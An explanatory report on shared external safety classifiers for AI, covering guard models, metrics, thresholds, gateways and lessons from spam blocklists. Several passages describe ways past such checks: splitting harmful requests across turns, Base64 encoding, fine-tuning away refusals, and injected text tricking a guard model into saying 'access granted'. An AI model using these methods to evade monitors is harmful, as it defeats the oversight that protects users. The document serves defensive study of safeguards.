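# Shared external safeguards: could one set of safety classifiers serve many AI providers?

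## What is an external safeguard, and what would it mean to share one?

An external safeguard is a check that runs outside an AI model. It reads what goes into the model or what comes out, and it can block that content, flag it or let it pass. The check usually relies on a guard model, which is a classifier trained to judge whether content breaks written rules and is often a small language model itself. The model being checked is called the protected model. The guard model and the protected model can come from different companies, and several large technology firms already offer their checks for use with competitors' models. Many AI providers might therefore be able to rely on the same checks, much as email providers came to rely on shared lists of spam senders.

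### One request, from user to user

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes how an application uses a commercial checking service. Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot. The shop's application first sends the prompt to the checker. If the prompt passes, the application forwards it to the protected model, which writes an answer. The application then sends the answer to the checker too, before the customer sees it.

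The two checks catch different problems. If the customer has pasted in a credit card number, the input check can stop it before it reaches the model. If the model summarises a web page and repeats a link to a phishing site, only the output check can catch it, because the request looked fine. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of guard models made in partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives the example of image generators, which can produce an inappropriate picture from a benign prompt. Blocking at the input also saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the output is more awkward, since the application may have to hold back text it would otherwise show as the model writes it.

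Detecting a problem and choosing how to respond are separate steps. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode, which logs a violation and lets the content through, and an "inspect and block" mode. Google Cloud advises customers to begin with logging to see how much the service would block before it blocks anything. The service in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns only a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of problem, and the customer's own code determines whether to block, retry or ask a person to look. Developers can also call it before an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as running code) uses a tool, and again when the tool returns a result.

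A check of this kind can examine only what the application sends it. Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately, without the rest of the conversation, so it may miss a harmful request that a user splits into several innocent-looking questions. It also does not decode text disguised in an encoding such as Base64.

### Refusals and bans are something else

Most people who have encountered an AI safeguard have seen a chatbot refuse a request. Developers train the model to do this, for instance by showing it many examples of declined requests, and the behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, can rapidly undo this behaviour. An external check still works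 after such training, provided that whoever runs the model leaves the check in place.

Refusals also change whenever the model does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks in tests built from jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. The company's earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%. The higher rate is an improvement, but a business that switched from Sol to Astra would have had no say in how its protection changed.

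Bans apply to accounts rather than content. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one appeal in ten. Unlike a check on a single message, a ban can take weeks of behaviour into account. But it applies only at the company that issued it, so the same person can open an account somewhere else.

Large developers use all of these together. OpenAI describes layers of trained refusals, separate safety classifiers, and offline work to detect and disrupt abusers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists monitoring as one of five current safeguard practices, alongside filtering the training data, later safety training, access control, and evaluation before release. Sharing an external check would therefore give a provider one layer, and the provider would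 still be responsible for the others.

### How to tell whether a guard model is any good

A guard model needs a policy, which is a set of written rules that define what content counts as a violation. Some guard models have a fixed list of harm categories built in, which researchers call a taxonomy. Others accept a policy along with each request. Many return a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the system treats the content as a violation. Model Armor offers three thresholds. The strictest flags content with even a slight indication of a violation, and Google Cloud recommends against it for general categories such as hate speech because it would block too much harmless content.

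The worked example below shows how to measure the result. Its counts are invented, but its share of harmful prompts (7%) is about that of ToxicChat, a public collection of real prompts that users sent to a chatbot.

| | Guard model flags it | Guard model passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Harmless prompts | 465 | 8,835 | 9,300 |
| Total | 1,025 | 8,975 | 10,000 |

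Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model catches: 560 / 700, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 465 / 9,300, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that were right: 560 / 1,025, or about 55%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.65

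Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false positive rate together, so an operator is always trading missed harm against blocked customers.

A guard model's F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If the same guard model kept its 80% recall and 5% false positive rate on XSTest, a hand-written set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that merely sound dangerous, its F1 would be about 0.86. On a service where only 10 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, it would catch 8 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, and its F1 would fall to 0.03. A provider that reads a high F1 on a leaderboard therefore still needs to know how much of its own traffic is harmful.

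Artificial Analysis states that no common standard exists for evaluating guard models. It compared them by running each one on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, including XSTest and ToxicChat, and averaging the three F1 scores with equal weight. It tested only prompts, so the results don't show how well the models screen outputs. It also declines to name a single best guard model, because a clinical tool can tolerate false alarms that would ruin a consumer chat app. Providers that share a guard model will therefore at least want different thresholds.

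### What "model-agnostic" requires

A safeguard is model-agnostic if it needs only the text, images or actions that pass in and out of the protected model. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a request. Probes are fast and take little compute, and they may detect problems that the visible text hides. But developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An outside company also cannot read the activations of a model whose weights it does not hold. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defences with GPT‑5.6, but another provider could not simply put them in front of its own model.

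Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a check can read that too, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra does. Outsiders generally see less of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, reports that Anthropic can return the full reasoning or a summary to the calling application, that OpenAI returns only summaries, and that Google's programming interface returns only a cryptographic signature. A check that needs the reasoning could in principle work with any model, but for now it is hard to move between vendors.

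In *OneShield*, DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present IBM's model-agnostic safeguard. They argue that safeguards built into a model may share its blind spots, are hard to adapt to a particular firm's rules, and can behave inconsistently. IBM's system instead runs several small detectors in parallel, independently of the protected model. A separate component holds the policies and determines the response, so a firm can change a rule in one place.

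The case for a shared safeguard is strongest for a business that uses several models at once. Google Cloud says Model Armor protects Gemini, OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models on any cloud, and AWS offers to apply its safeguards to models from OpenAI and Google. With Model Armor, a business can also set a minimum level of protection for all its applications. Vendors release new models often and retire old ones on a published timetable. A business that keeps its checks outside the model can replace the model without rewriting its rules.

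These claims come from sellers and concern only compatibility. A service that accepts text from any model may still judge some models' text better than others'. At least one company already routinely runs checks on another company's model. Ansari notes that Google runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that users send to Anthropic's models on Google's cloud, in addition to whatever filtering Anthropic does.

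### Five things that providers could share

Sharing a safeguard here means sharing it between providers, so a firm that puts one check in front of all its own models doesn't count. Such sharing could take at least five forms, which have quite different requirements.

A hosted checking service is the most complete form of sharing. One organisation runs the guard model, and everyone else sends it content and receives a verdict or a score. OpenAI's Moderation API already works this way and is free. A provider that uses such a service must send its users' words to an outside party and depend on that party's speed and uptime for every request it checks.

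Providers could instead share guard model weights, which each provider downloads and runs. User content then stays in-house, but the provider must supply the hardware and engineers and install each update itself. For its speed test, Artificial Analysis hosted every guard model itself except omni-moderation, which OpenAI offers only as a hosted service. Two of the models it hosted were also from OpenAI.

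Sharing a written policy is an even lighter arrangement. A provider that adopts one needs either a guard model that can apply rules supplied at run time or the means to train one. It must also accept someone else's judgment about what is forbidden and what is merely unpleasant. For example, the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests forbids help with weapons, fraud and malware, but exempts sensitive topics that come up in education, news, fiction or self-defence.

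Providers can train and test their own guard models on labelled examples, which are prompts or answers that people have already marked as harmful or harmless. To do this, a provider needs a team that can do the work, trust in the original labellers' judgement, and a licence that permits the intended use. ToxicChat's licence, for example, rules out commercial use.

Finally, providers could share lists of known bad items. For images this usually means hash matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already identified as illegal. The provider has to fingerprint every upload and keep its copy of the list current. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child-exploitation reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching. Another 2,018, which hash matching would have missed, came from a classifier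 that looks for abuse images not yet confirmed or on any list.

Little of this is shared yet. Ansari compares four large vendors and finds four designs: Amazon sells a configurable layer, Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, OpenAI offers a separate endpoint for free, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds by category. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, describes the result for developers, who face duplicated tools that often do not work together and struggle to keep them up to date. The participants called for safety infrastructure that the whole field could use.

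### Three conditions for common infrastructure

Any of the five would have to meet three conditions to fill that role. First, it has to work across models, which means it must stay accurate, not just be able to connect, when the protected model comes from another vendor or changes suddenly.

A shared safeguard's failures also have to be tolerable when they affect many providers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends several layers of imperfect safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes", so that if a request slips past one layer, another will probably stop it. A guard model that every provider uses tends to correlate failures across providers, since a prompt that gets past it at one company may well get past it at all of them. But a provider with no safeguard may still be better off with a flawed shared one.

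Someone also has to maintain the guard model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats maintenance as its own category of safeguard and tells developers to reassess their defences regularly, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists ease of updating as one of the main advantages of external classifiers, but warns that fixed categories and finite labelled data limit what they can catch. Updating a guard model takes new examples and paid staff for as long as anyone depends on it.

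## How does a guard model that works with any AI model reach its verdict?

Most guard models are language models with some further training, and they reach a verdict the way any language model writes text. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text so far. In a guard model, only the scores for a few label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", matter.

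### From a filled-in template to a probability

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-part template that software fills in and passes to the guard model. The first part states the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the AI's. The second part gives the guidelines, a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each one allows and forbids. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The third part is the conversation, and the fourth is the output format. The guard model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, list the violated categories on the second.

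The task line matters because the user's message and the AI's reply can get different verdicts. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the first token it produces settles the verdict. Software can read the scores of both tokens at that position and convert them into a probability with a function called the softmax. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the general formula, which covers any set of label words. With two labels it is:

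P(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Suppose the score for "unsafe", u, is 2.0 and the score for "safe", s, is 0.5. Then exp(u) is about 7.39, exp(s) is about 1.65, and the probability of "unsafe" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so a gap of zero always gives 0.5 and a gap of 1.5 always gives about 0.82. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would block this text, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would let it through, since reaching 0.9 takes a gap of about 2.2.

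Many systems read the guard model's written verdict instead of computing this number. If the guard model always writes its highest-scoring label, this is equivalent to fixing the threshold at 0.5. A provider that relies on written verdicts loses its main way to trade missed harm against false alarms. In its tests of safeguards for AI agents, *RePolicy* (2026) used token scores for only one specialised guard model, Google's ShieldGemma, and written verdicts for all the others.

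Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found their probabilities overconfident. On one set of test prompts, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The researchers sorted predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. Even the best guard model for prompts was off by 14.4 percentage points on average, and the best for responses by 11.4. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean a 95% chance of harm. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. This brings confidence closer to actual accuracy but leaves the ranking of items unchanged, so the guard model becomes no better at telling harmful text from harmless.

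Anyone can edit Llama Guard's categories, because they are part of its prompt template. To train the model to judge only by the categories listed there, Meta sometimes deleted categories that a training example did not violate. At other times it deleted the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's, on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds (1 is perfect). With descriptions and two to four examples per category, it scored 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own moderation service. So prompting can partly adapt a guard model to another organisation's rules, though the gains here were small and the two sets of rules already overlapped.

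### Refusals and borderline cases

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three judgements in one call rather than a single label: whether the request is harmful, whether the AI refused it, and whether the response is harmful. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, illustrate the refusal judgement with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a classifier that looks only for harm cannot tell them apart, and the provider would not learn from it that its model was refusing harmless requests.

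The same work shows how much people disagree about the right label. Three annotators judged each test item. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on refusals but only 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful responses. So some of the errors a benchmark counts against a guard model are cases where people disagree about the right label.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a label for such disputes. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sets out nine categories and three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team trained a stricter and a looser version of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe data, and marked the items on which the two disagreed. An operator then picks strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. F1 scores for the largest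 version, which has 8 billion parameters, show how much depends on that choice:

| Test set (English prompts) | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The people who labelled Aegis applied a stricter standard than those who labelled ToxicChat, and no single setting suits both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this guard model an average of 90.0, using the better mode for each test set. A provider must pick a mode for unlabelled traffic. When either mode is used for every test set, the average is about 86, roughly level with WildGuard's 85.8 and just below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard.

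The taxonomy also reflects its developer's choices. Qwen3Guard's taxonomy covers copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", defined as deliberately spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Llama Guard's original six categories include neither. A provider that adopts a guard model with a fixed taxonomy accepts these choices unless it switches categories off.

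Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version, which judges each token as the protected model writes it. A provider can then cut off a harmful answer partway through instead of holding back the whole answer for checking. The reported loss of accuracy from streaming is modest.

### Guard models that read the policy

A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people labelled under a policy. It isn't given the policy itself, so it infers the rules from what the flagged examples have in common. When the rules change, someone has to relabel the examples and train the classifier again. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to avoid this, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how it works.

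The developer sends two inputs, a written policy and the content to judge. The guard model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a conclusion. The developer can read the reasoning, revise the policy and try again without retraining the model. The policy can cover matters outside what AI companies usually define as safety. OpenAI's examples are finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that the company trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

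Gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b (roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters), and handles only text. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Anyone can download both sets of weights for free, and use, modify and deploy them under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST, which works on open safety tools.

OpenAI tested its guard model by giving it several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. By this strict measure, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives accuracies of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. For example, a guard model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right on only 48% of items. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used,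 so readers can't calculate the accuracy per policy.

On the same test, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 model scored 43.2%, and the two general-purpose models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32% each. Training a model to apply policies clearly helped. Still, a provider that uses gpt-oss-safeguard to check several policies in one pass should expect at least one wrong label on more than half of items this difficult.

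On simpler tests with one verdict per item, the 120b model did no better than the 20b model, despite being six times larger. Both reached an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. On ToxicChat, the 120b model reached 79.3% and the 20b model 79.9%.

OpenAI names two main limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, so a dedicated classifier may be the better choice for complex risks. Its reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes the model hard to run on all of a platform's content.

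The written reasoning is also a less reliable record than it appears. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the developer's policy, so an auditor may be reading a justification based on the wrong rule.

A guard model that follows instructions has a further weakness, because the text it checks may come from an attacker and contain instructions of its own. Inan and colleagues raised this risk for Llama Guard. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick gpt-oss-safeguard into saying "access granted" against its instructions. The 20b version resisted in 51% of tests, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model it came from. The specialised training did not make the models harder to trick, though OpenAI tested them as chatbots and the rates may differ when they classify content.

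Mistral's Shieldstral lets the provider write its own rules as yes/no questions, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, but it doesn't write out its reasoning. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply the same softmax as before, with "yes" and "no" as the labels and a default threshold of 0.5. To teach the guard model to attend to the question, they had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. For instance, a text about kidnapping would get the answer "yes" to a question about kidnapping and "no" to one about physical violence.

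Mistral tested Shieldstral on 90 questions from a taxonomy designed separately from the one used in training. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Mistral designed the test and used language models to write and check its items, so an outside replication would be useful. If the result holds, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that produces one token scores only about three points lower than a model nearly seven times its size that reasons at length. Shieldstral needs a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Each request carries only one question, so a provider that wants separate scores for ten categories has to run the model ten times.

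IBM's Granite Guardian also takes a criterion with each request and answers yes or no, and the developer can turn its reasoning on or off. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents another compromise, in which the guard model's first token gives a probability for each risk category and the model writes an explanation only on request.

### Checks that already sit in front of several vendors' models

A company other than the AI provider can run any of these guard models. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of web traffic, sells a gateway that sits between an application and AI vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* follows one blocked request, in which a user asks OpenAI's GPT-4o mini how to steal company data without being detected. The gateway first sends the prompt to Meta's Llama Guard, running on Cloudflare's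 own servers, which flags it under non-violent crimes. The customer has set that category to "block", so the gateway returns an error. OpenAI never receives the prompt, and the customer pays for no tokens.

Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* lists 13 harm categories. Customers can set each one to ignore, flag or block, with separate settings for prompts and responses. If the guard model fails to respond, the gateway blocks the request when the customer has set any category to block, but lets it through unchecked when the customer has only asked for flags.

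Streamed answers, which appear word by word, are harder to screen. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway checks a streamed response and logs the result, but the user receives the full text whatever the verdict. A customer who overlooked this could believe that the gateway was blocking harmful answers when it was only logging the results of its checks. On the other interface, the gateway holds the response until the check is complete, so the response no longer streams.

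Amazon separates the check from the model, so its safeguards can cover other vendors' models. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a customer can have any text assessed without calling one of Amazon's AI models. The newer service for AI agents offers separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and attempts to extract a model's instructions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). Google's Model Armor works similarly.

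Microsoft's Azure Content Safety can also serve as a separate check. The software company WSO2 offers it in a gateway alongside Amazon's service, IBM's Granite Guardian and a guard model from Nvidia, so a customer can swap one for another.

Swapping one guard model for another takes extra work because their outputs differ in format. When Meta compared Llama Guard with other tools in 2023, OpenAI's service returned a probability for each category and Microsoft's returned a whole number from 0 to 6. Adapters such as any-guardrail, a software library from Mozilla.ai, translate these outputs into one common format. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a page of the library's documentation, describes the adapter for an Nvidia guard model. The adapter marks content as invalid if the guard model finds harm in either the prompt or the response. It also takes the cautious choice of marking content as invalid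 if it cannot parse the verdict. It returns no score for this guard model, so a provider that switches to it from one with scores can no longer use its score threshold. *Bedrock Guardrails*, another page of the documentation, covers Amazon's paid service. An adapter saves engineers work, but the meaning of "invalid" still depends on the underlying guard model's rules.

### What the Artificial Analysis comparison can tell a provider

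Artificial Analysis compared 15 models: dedicated guard models, OpenAI's moderation service, and two general-purpose models that it prompted to act as classifiers. It reports recall and specificity, which is the share of harmless content that a guard model lets through (100% minus the false positive rate). The main result is a trade-off between the two, with some guard models catching more harmful prompts than others but also blocking more harmless ones.

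Four of the 15 models come from Nvidia, which partnered on the work. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes every prompt it used so others can check the results.

The choice of test data probably matters more than the partnership. Of the 7,232 prompts, 5,083 come from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Since the three F1 scores count equally, one XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of one from ToxicChat. WildGuard has an advantage on WildGuardTest because its makers built the training and test data in the same way. Guard models that read a policy are at a disadvantage because Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for all three datasets, whose labels reflect other people's rules. A guard model that applied the policy perfectly would still lose points wherever the labellers' rules differed from it.

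A guard model with a good F1 can also raise many false alarms. Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 0.89 for its Nvidia example on WildGuard's data, but the same model wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so these figures overstate the rate of false alarms a typical customer would see. A provider whose users ask about medicine, crime fiction or computer security would see more false alarms than a typical customer.

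### Speed and cost

Artificial Analysis calls a guard model a "tax on every request" because it adds delay and expense without adding a feature. Artificial Analysis timed each guard model on 450 prompts, sent one at a time. This compares delay fairly for a single user but doesn't show how many requests a server could handle at once.

Reasoning slows a guard model down. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) measured an average of 0.019 seconds for guard models that answer directly. Unrestricted reasoning added 171%, bringing the total to about 0.05 seconds, while limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 35%. The tests ran under favourable conditions, with eight data-centre processors and requests handled in batches. Cloudflare's customers should expect about half a second per request, and more for long texts, which the gateway splits into pieces and checks separately.

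Much smaller classifiers can be faster still. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) argue in *Opir* that guard models with 7 to 22 billion parameters are too slow and costly for large deployments because they generate their verdicts one token at a time. Opir instead uses an encoder network, which reads the text and the candidate labels together and scores all the labels at once. It typically takes under 30 milliseconds to process a text of 1,024 tokens, and its smallest version takes under 10.

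OpenAI combines the two approaches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall flag content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they flag. Sometimes this slower check runs in the background, so the user doesn't wait and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. A small provider would struggle to devote a similar proportion to safety, so the first stage, which needs less computing power, is the more natural one to share.

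### A hundred harmful conversations in ten million

The harms that worry AI companies most are also very rare, and rarity changes what a flag is worth. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard model has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent on any of the benchmarks above. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. Now give the same guard model, with the same threshold, to a provider that attracts far more abuse:

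| | 100 harmful in 10 million | 100,000 harmful in 10 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flags | 95 | 95,000 |
| Wrong flags | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 91% |

The guard model flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 950 at both providers. At the first provider, the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 105. At the second, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to almost 10 to 1.

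Whether to block depends on these odds and on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose both providers consider missing a harmful conversation 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, and count each wrong block as one unit of harm. For the first provider, blocking prevents 95 × 100 = 9,500 units of harm and causes about 10,000, so it does slightly more harm than good. For the second, it prevents 9.5 million units and causes 9,900. The first provider therefore needs a higher threshold or a milder response than blocking, while the second could lower its threshold to catch more harmful conversations. If a missed conversation might help someone build a biological weapon, though, the first provider may consider it far more than 100 times as bad as a wrong block, which would justify the original threshold.

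A default threshold cannot take any of this into account. Developers usually train guard models on data in which harm is common: 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's labelled data were harmful. If a guard model's scores were perfectly accurate probabilities on data split evenly between harmful and harmless, a score of 0.99 would mean odds of 99 to 1 in favour of harm. If the first provider's traffic differed from that data only in how rare harm is, the same score would mean about a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, and a score would have to reach 0.99999 to mean even odds. Overconfident guard models, which give most of their scores near 0 or 1, are unlikely to make such fine distinctions reliably.

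A second check helps more than a very high threshold. The first provider could send its 10,095 flagged conversations, about 0.1% of its traffic, to a slower guard model that reasons about each one. If it flagged 90% of the harmful conversations and cleared 99% of the harmless ones (figures invented for illustration), about 86 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, few enough for people to review. In practice the second check would probably do worse, because the harmless conversations that reach it are the ones that already look harmful.

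Each provider therefore has to tune a shared guard model to its own traffic, but for rare harms it can't estimate recall from a random sample of that traffic. If its staff reviewed 10,000 random conversations, they would find about 10 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of the false positive rate, but most likely no harmful conversations. To estimate recall, the provider would have to use test prompts written for the purpose or examples collected elsewhere, and its own users may phrase their requests differently.

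## What do spam blocklists and image-hash databases show about shared filtering?

Email administrators have combined a shared filter with local settings since 1997. One organisation keeps a list of suspicious senders, and many mail servers consult it, each applying its own rules. Online platforms share fingerprints of known child abuse images in a similar way. A guard model has to judge new text or images, whereas both of these systems mostly record what somebody has already found.

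### One lookup in a spam blocklist

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) that had sent them spam. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) reports that they first distributed it as a feed for network routers. Many network managers wanted to use the list but weren't prepared to run such a feed, so Rand and Vixie also published it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name such as example.com into an IP address. Mail servers already used the DNS, so they could check the list with one more DNS query.

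Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server to deliver a message, and the server uses a blocklist called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's name, and asks the DNS for the address of 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. It reverses the numbers because a domain name starts with its most specific part, while an IP address ends with it. If 192.0.2.99 is not on the list, the DNS replies that no such name exists. If it is, the reply is a code, usually 127.0.0.2. The code looks like an IP address, but addresses beginning with 127 always point back to the computer that uses them, so a program that mistakes the code for a real address won't send traffic to another machine. The list's operator should also attach a short text explaining the entry.

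Different codes can stand for different kinds of entry. Spamhaus, a large blocklist operator, lets a mail server check three of its lists with one query. Spamhaus' *Available Zones* and Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* explain the replies, of which these are the main ones:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No such name | The address is on none of the three lists |
| 127.0.0.2 | Likely source of spam, or a host for spammers |
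| 127.0.0.4 | Machine infected with malware |
| 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 | Address that should not send email directly, such as a home broadband connection |
| 127.255.255.254 | Error: the query came through a public DNS service |

One address can produce several codes. Spamhaus' *DQS Requests* gives an example with four, and tells developers to read them all instead of acting on the first.

The receiving server then applies its own rules. Levine writes that servers commonly check several lists in turn and reject the connection at the first match. Some also check lists of trusted senders and accept a match there. Legitimate senders usually appear on no list, and the server lets them through. Other servers count each match toward an overall score for the message.

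Checking a blocklist takes very little time or computing power. Spamhaus says that its network of more than 80 servers usually answers within a few milliseconds, and a mail server can reuse a recent answer instead of sending a new query. By rejecting a message at this stage, the mail server avoids running slower content filters and virus scanners on it. Spamhaus answers billions of public queries a day for free. Businesses and heavy users pay, and some keep a local copy that updates every few minutes.

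### What went wrong with blocklists

By 2012 there were more than 700 public spam blocklists, and tens of thousands of sites used the popular ones (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*). Lewis and Sergeant, whose guidelines grew out of an internet research group on spam, report that the first list had a major impact on spammers who sent from fixed addresses. The spammers responded by sending through other people's unsecured mail servers and badly written web forms, and other operators started new lists to catch them.

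Lewis and Sergeant do not rate any list's accuracy. They say that every comparison depends on the mix of mail in the test and on local policy, and they suggest that administrators try a list on their own mail. Spamhaus describes wrongful rejections from its combined lists as "very low" but gives no rate. A mail administrator choosing a blocklist is in much the same position as an AI provider reading a guard model's F1 score, which may not hold for the provider's own traffic.

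Some wrongful rejections result from deliberate choices. An operator that sees spam from a few addresses may list the whole surrounding range, so innocent senders in that range have their mail refused. Lewis and Sergeant accept this practice as long as the operator discloses how aggressive its listings are. They also accept "spite listings", in which an operator adds the addresses of people who have insulted it, if the published criteria say so. They argue that operators publish opinions and that "responsibility for filter decisions remains ultimately with you, the postmaster".

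An accurate list can also do harm when it is used for the wrong purpose. Spamhaus keeps a list of internet addresses that should not send email directly, and it warns websites not to use that list to block visitors. Many of the addresses belong to ordinary home users, so blocking them would shut out legitimate visitors.

Senders need a way to get off a list. Under the guidelines, operators should answer a removal request within two days and must answer within seven. Listings should normally expire unless the reason for them persists. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that many operators remove an address whenever asked, because a good detector will soon list it again if the spam continues. They forbid charging for removal, which they say comes close to extortion, and advise administrators to avoid lists that charge. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists*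 (2012) puts that advice at the top.

The worst failures came from the blocklists' own operators. Several closed their lists by marking every address on the internet as a spammer, sometimes without warning, to force administrators to stop sending queries. Any server still using such a list could have rejected all its mail. Other operators deleted every entry, which silently switched the filter off. Levine describes someone re-registering an abandoned list's domain name and setting it to answer every query with the address of a web server. Many mail servers treat any answer as a match, so this could make every sender appear to be on the list. Attackers have also flooded some lists with traffic to knock them offline.

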